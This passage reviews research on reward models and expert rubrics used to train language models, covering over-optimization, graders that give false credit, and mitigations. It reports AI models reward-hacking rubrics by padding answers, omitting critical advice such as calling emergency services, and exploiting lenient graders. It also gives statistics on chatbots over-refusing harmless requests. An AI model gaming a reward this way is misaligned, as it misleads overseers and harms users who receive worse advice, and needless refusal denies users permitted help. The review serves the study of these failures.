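In theory, scoring attributes separately makes over-optimization harder, because a model that pads its answers to seem more helpful might lose as much on verbosity as it gains on helpfulness.

Go and colleagues tested this by generating up to 256 answers to each question and picking the one with the highest reward. In one test, they trained two reward models of the same kind on separate halves of the data and checked whether the second also gave high scores to the answers picked by the first. As the number of candidates grew, the scores from two ordinary reward models moved further apart, while those from two models built from features stayed close. In another test, an existing preference model stood in for the human raters. The gap between its scores and the reward grew for both kinds of model, but less for the one built from features.

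This stability is plausible, because a formula with 14 adjustable weights has far less room to learn accidental patterns than a network with three billion. But a stable score can still be wrong, so the researchers had another AI model, Claude 2, compare the answer each method rated best out of 16 with a random one. In one data set, Claude 2 preferred the answer chosen by features 74 percent of the time and the answer chosen by an ordinary reward model 59 percent of the time. In the other, the figures were 58 and 56 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

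The comparison also changed both whether the judgment was split and how the scores were produced. The ordinary reward model was a language model retrained to produce a score, while the feature scores came from asking the same language model questions in plain words. Asking the language model one question about overall quality would have separated the benefit of splitting the judgment from the benefit of asking questions instead of retraining.

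In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) set a harder test, with requests that differed from those in the reward models' training data. They compared several ways of using overall preferences and the human attribute ratings from HelpSteer2, and used a larger model trained on human preferences as the standard.

Averaging the scores of two separate reward models, one for preferences and one for attributes, had mixed results. Training a language model against the average steadily improved its answers, as scored by the larger model. But using the average to pick the best of up to 405 answers worked less well than using the preference model alone. Attribute ratings are scarcer than preferences, so the attribute model was weaker and made the average less reliable.

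A single network that learned both tasks did much better than either approach. It had two outputs, one for the overall preference and one for the attributes, and was trained to minimize the sum of their errors. Its overall score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores, because training on the attribute ratings had improved the network's internal representation of an answer. People's local judgments can thus be valuable as training data even if the final reward is a single overall score.

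Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. One condition is that attribute scores and overall preference generally rise together. The guarantee covers only the average, so an answer could still score very badly on correctness if it scored well on everything else. The standard in these tests was also a model of overall preferences, so an answer that both models overrated would have counted as a success.

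### Right choices for wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Developers usually train them only on whether the choice matches a person's. A model that guesses will be right half the time, so it can earn many rewards without finding the real difference between the answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared such critiques with ones that people had written. Among the models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice with a flawed critique in 26 percent of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 34 percent. In mathematics, however, right answers with invalid reasoning were rare.

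These percentages may be too high, because the test counted a critique as flawed if its main points differed from those of the human critique. Two engineers could reject the same dam analysis for different, equally serious errors. The method used to produce these figures agreed with the researchers' hand labels on about 92 percent of 49 examples.

They then used the human critiques in training. A reward model received 0 for a wrong choice. For a right choice it received 1, plus a bonus if its critique raised the same main points as the person's. For two small models, this worked better than rewarding the choice alone. Written reasons had not helped in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where a reward model trained to write out people's justifications scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for one trained to state only the choice. The results may differ because imitating a justification teaches a model to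 sound like a reviewer, while the bonus requires it to find the same faults the person found.

Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers trained another model to predict the bonus for examples without them. This worked about as well as using human critiques throughout. The human verdict still determines whether a critique counts, so if raters consistently choose the wrong answer, a critique that explains why they are wrong earns no reward.

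## Expert rubrics graded item by item

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, usually with points for each. An expert writes the list, an AI grader marks whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula adds up the points. Developers use the total to test models on open-ended requests and as a reward in training. The expert decides in advance what a good answer should contain and how much each part is worth, rather than marking clauses, steps or broken rules in an actual answer. The AI grader makes the local judgments instead.

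Suppose the owner of a small dam asks an AI system what to do about muddy water seeping from its base. An engineer writes a rubric with six criteria, one of them a penalty, for grading two answers. The first answer reads, "Muddy seepage can mean that the dam is eroding from the inside. Photograph the spot and measure the flow. Lower the reservoir if you can do so safely, and have a dam engineer inspect it this week." The second reads, "Call the emergency services now. The dam may be eroding from the inside."

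| Criterion | Points | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the owner to call the emergency services at once | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Explains that the dam may be eroding from the inside | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Advises lowering the reservoir if this is safe | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Suggests recording the flow | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Recommends an inspection by a dam engineer | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Suggests plugging the leak | −6 | 0 | 0 |
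| Total | | 15 | 15 |

Both answers earn 15 of 25 possible points, or 60 percent. The first leaves out the one step that could save people downstream but makes up the lost points with three smaller steps.

### How physicians checked the grader

The best-known rubrics of this kind belong to HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for judging the replies. Some criteria apply to a single conversation, while another 34, on which physicians agreed, apply to many. One of these is whether a reply clearly tells someone to seek emergency care. A reply's score is the points it earns, minus penalties, divided by the most it could earn.

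Physicians also marked whether thousands of replies met the 34 shared criteria, so researchers can compare an AI grader's marks with theirs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the results as a balanced F1 score, which counts met and unmet criteria equally. Guessing scores about 0.5 at best. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 and the average physician 0.65. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 overall but only 0.45 on criteria about how detailed a reply should be, where physicians scored 0.57.

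GPT-4.1 agreed with individual physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another. This doesn't show that it has better medical judgment, because a grader that always gives the most common opinion will agree with individuals more often than they agree among themselves. The physicians' own agreement score was also not far above what guessing would produce. Even with the medical judgment broken into specific criteria, physicians still disagreed about whether a reply met them.

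### Rules for refusing a request

OpenAI had used a similar method to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) split a safety policy into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as whether it apologizes briefly or criticizes the user. An AI grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward is the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness plus a weighted sum of these probabilities and of a few combinations of them.

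The researchers specified only how replies should rank, not how many points to deduct for a lecture. For a dangerous request, a short and polite refusal ranks above a preachy one, which ranks above compliance. A program then looked for weights that reproduced this order on about 6,700 requests, each with four AI-written replies. People labeled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader judged 94 percent of the statements correctly, the next largest 75 percent and the smallest 44 percent.

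For comparison, annotators rated whole replies from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines, and the researchers trained another chatbot on those ratings. Team members then judged the chatbots' replies without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

| Safety training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings of whole replies | 100.0% | 84.7% |
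| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into one figure, 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human ratings, which weights both kinds of failure about equally. If an unsafe reply is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal, and the two kinds of request are equally common, the chatbot trained on human ratings does better.

The gap may also be weak evidence about the effect of splitting the judgment. The first chatbot trained on human ratings refused every harmless request in the test, because the annotators had collected too few examples of bad refusals. The researchers fixed the data, but some of the problem may have remained.

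### Who should add up the points?

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested the formula more directly by turning the same rubrics into rewards in two ways. In the explicit version, an AI grader marks each criterion and a formula computes the weighted sum. In the implicit version, the grader reads the answer and the whole rubric, then gives one score from 1 to 10. This repeats the comparison between PIP and POP, with a language model in place of the operators.

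AI models wrote these rubrics, mostly from reference answers, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. The researchers trained a small language model with each reward, then tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and GPQA's graduate-level science questions.

| Reward in training | HealthBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Overall score, with the reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
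| Weighted sum, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Overall score, same rubrics | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Overall score, same rubrics | 31.9% | 36.6% |

Models trained on the overall score did better than those trained on the weighted sum in all four comparisons, by 2 to 6 points. HealthBench itself uses a weighted sum, so it should, if anything, have favored the model trained that way. The science results are less certain because scores varied by 2 to 5 points when the researchers repeated the test on the same model.

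In the first two rows, a grader that saw the reference answer but no rubric did about as well as one that saw a rubric written from that answer. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from telling the grader what a good answer contains, rather than from dividing that content into criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues think the grader can adjust the importance of each criterion to the question, while a formula has fixed weights. In their formula, an "essential" criterion counts 1.0, avoiding a common pitfall 0.8, an important criterion 0.7, and an optional one 0.3. An answer that fails an essential criterion is supposed to be invalid. But given how common each kind is in the medical rubrics, the essential criteria make up only about 43 percent of the total weight, so an answer could fail all of them and still earn about 57 percent.

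The weights made little difference when the grader gave an overall score. In a separate test, models trained with the weights scored 37.2 percent, and those trained without them scored 37.6 percent.

### Higher scores for worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison in 2026 with a different language model, grader and set of medical rubrics, and trained each version three times. It reports two measures. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which were not used in training.

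| Reward in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The model's answers became four times as long, and in one, the advice to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters. The lower limit made answers 42 percent shorter but hardly improved appropriateness, so length alone did not cause the drop.

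The researchers found the incentive before training the model, by editing its answers to 300 medical questions and recalculating the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore drop the key advice, mention one more item and still score higher.

Grouping criteria makes it harder for an answer to make up for failing one criterion by passing others, because a group earns points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose the engineer puts the emergency call, the explanation and the ban on plugging the leak in one group worth 21 points, and the other three criteria in a group worth 10. The first answer now gets 10 of 31 points, or 32 percent, and the second gets 68 percent. An answer can still make up for failing one group by passing another.

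The paper's own proposal is the rewritten groups, which also state what would make an answer fail. In medicine, they did no better than one overall score from the same grader. In everyday dialogue, the overall score also beat the weighted sum in all three training runs. In science, the overall score helped much less. It and the unedited groups recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. In writing tasks, appropriateness rose by 16 points under the weighted sum instead of falling.

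None of the medical rewards in the table brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. That model has an advantage on this measure because it writes short, cautious answers that omit much of what the other criteria require. Both sets of scores also came from an AI grader that had agreed only moderately well with physicians.

### Checklists against reward models

Adding up weighted checklist scores can still be better than using no checklist. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a system that writes a separate checklist for each request, with a weight for every item. An AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 on every item, and a short program also checks items such as whether a required word appears. The system uses the weighted average to choose which of two answers the language model should learn from.

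The comparison included two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and the same AI judge giving one overall score without a checklist. FollowBench and InFoBench test whether answers follow specific instructions. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers a model's answers to another model's.

| Training signal | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
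| None | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| AI judge, overall score | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| AI judge, checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The checklist beat the overall score from the same judge on all four tests. Part of its lead came from the programs, but it still scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them. Compared with the reward models, the checklist did best when the test was scored by counting satisfied instructions, while Skywork did best when a judge compared whole answers.

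This experiment compared a verdict computed from rubric items with an overall verdict made without a rubric, so it cannot separate the effect of the rubric from that of the formula. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a judge that reads the rubric and then gives its own score, and that judge did best. The two studies would be consistent if the rubric helps but the weighted sum loses some of that benefit. Translation raters who marked errors before giving a score showed the same pattern.

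Checklist scores were also worse than the reward models at predicting which answers people prefer. On the safety questions in RewardBench, they ranked the better answer higher 71 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the reward model Skywork. Yet training with Skywork made the language model worse at following instructions on FollowBench. Agreement with human choices is evidently a poor guide to how well a score will work in training.

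### Criteria that overlap and qualities nobody listed

Rubrics often reward the same thing twice. In a paper by Gunjal and colleagues, a medical rubric on how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient awards 5 points for applying the right formula and 3 more for showing the steps of that calculation. Recommending the safe dose, which is much lower than the calculated one, earns 5 points. The calculation therefore earns up to 8 points, more than the recommendation that the patient's treatment depends on.

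Overlap is probably not the main problem, though. In the medical rubrics used by *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, about 11 percent of the criteria were duplicates. The reweighted version gave no points for duplicates or formatting criteria and tripled the points for critical ones, but appropriateness did not improve. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) removes overlap earlier. It has several models each draft a checklist for the same question, then merges the drafts, keeping only the items that most of them included. This also discards any good criterion that only one model included.

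What a rubric leaves out can do more harm. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Less than 9 percent went to checking that statements were true or that something was absent. HealthBench is more balanced, with corresponding shares of 76 and 22.5 percent. The imbalance is understandable, because an expert can list ten facts that a good answer should mention but not every falsehood or digression that it should avoid.

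Mahmoud and colleagues trained a language model on such rubrics using a good grader, then had three leading AI models compare its medical answers with those of the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 86 percent of requests when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78 percent when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

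The overall verdicts may also be wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two AI judges to run similar comparisons without a rubric. In medicine, both judges usually preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a weighted sum. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1 percent of the pairs it could decide, while the other preferred it in 90 percent. The medical result is therefore much firmer than the scientific one.

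The two papers also explain the damage differently. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the item scores, since changing only the combination rule recovered more than a third of the loss. Both explanations can be right. A grader who gives an overall score can mark down a rambling answer even if rambling isn't in the rubric.

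The checklist system had a gap of this kind early on. The model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The developers added one item to every checklist, with the highest possible weight, asking whether the response addresses the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone. This item is close to a holistic judgment, but its score is included in the weighted sum with the others.

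### Graders that give credit too easily

Even a complete rubric fails if the grader credits criteria that an answer does not meet. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83 percent of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent. The researchers then took the criteria that a grader began to credit during training and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

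With the weak grader, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. The model trained with the weak grader reached its best HealthBench score less than halfway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, even though its reward kept rising.

Even a 17 percent error rate is a problem, because the model learns to produce whatever the grader wrongly accepts. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their grader, which may be one reason their weighted sums did poorly.

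The false credits fall into three groups of similar size. In 36 percent of cases, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35 percent, the grader credited something the answer never stated. In 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The engineer can reduce the first kind by splitting "explains the danger and tells the owner to call for help" into two criteria, although this gives the model more items on which to score points.

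Graders may also credit unstated content because of the halo effect, the tendency to let a good overall impression influence every rating. Mahmoud and colleagues' graders marked the whole rubric in one pass, so an impression formed on the first criterion could affect the rest. But a careless grader would make the same mistakes. Comparing these marks with marks from a separate request for each criterion would help distinguish the halo effect from carelessness.

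Specific human guidance seems to make AI graders more accurate. Wang and colleagues had AI models judge AI critiques with and without a person's main points for comparison. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 92 to 73 percent, and that of the smaller GPT-5-mini from 86 to 49 percent.

A formula can add up the grader's probability that each criterion is met, instead of yes-or-no marks. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that this barely changes the result when the grader is confident, because the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

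### Several graders, the same mistakes

Using several graders is an obvious remedy, but how much it helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

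Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues report that in 2025 Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion about more capable models, using a measure that also includes the probabilities a model gives to each answer. Replacing weak graders with strong ones therefore reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more alike.

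Suppose three graders are each wrong about 10 percent of criteria. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If all three share one judgment half the time and judge independently otherwise, their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the vote is wrong 6.4 percent of the time. By the formula for correlated judgments, the three are then equivalent to only 1.5 independent graders.

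Shared errors also distort comparisons between models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. An expert's rubric should reduce this problem because the grader no longer has to rely entirely on its own answer, but the problem remains where the rubric leaves the grader to decide what is true.

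Training can widen the gap between judges related to the training grader and unrelated ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the training grader's family was already more lenient than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an unrelated judge, before training. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, it passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, and after training that share rose to nearly half. A developer who tests a model with a judge from the training grader's family will therefore miss much of the damage from training.

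### Attempts to make rubrics harder to exploit

Improving the grader has the clearest measured benefit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, training with the weak grader lowered overall answer quality, judged without a rubric, by 2.3 points on the seven-point scale, while training with the strong grader lowered it by 1.0. In the science runs, the strong grader reduced the loss from 1.7 points to 0.3.

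They also found a way to tell when to stop training. The model writes some answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how probable it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. In all four main runs, its correlation with the scores from the panel of three models was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The weak grader's reward did not show when to stop. Stopping in time prevents some of the damage, but the model still learns nothing about qualities that the rubric omits.

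*Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step so that a model cannot rely on a fixed template. If all criteria have equal weights, an answer's average score over many of these partial rubrics equals its score on the full one. Any benefit must therefore come from the variation between steps, because the method doesn't add missing criteria or stop high scores on easy criteria from making up for low scores on important ones.

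Exploitation is also hard to study when nobody knows what is wrong with a grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets around this by building known biases into a grader and observing how a model learns to exploit them. The engineer could run a simpler check on her own rubric by taking a good answer, deleting the instruction to call the emergency services, adding three harmless suggestions, and seeing whether the score goes up.
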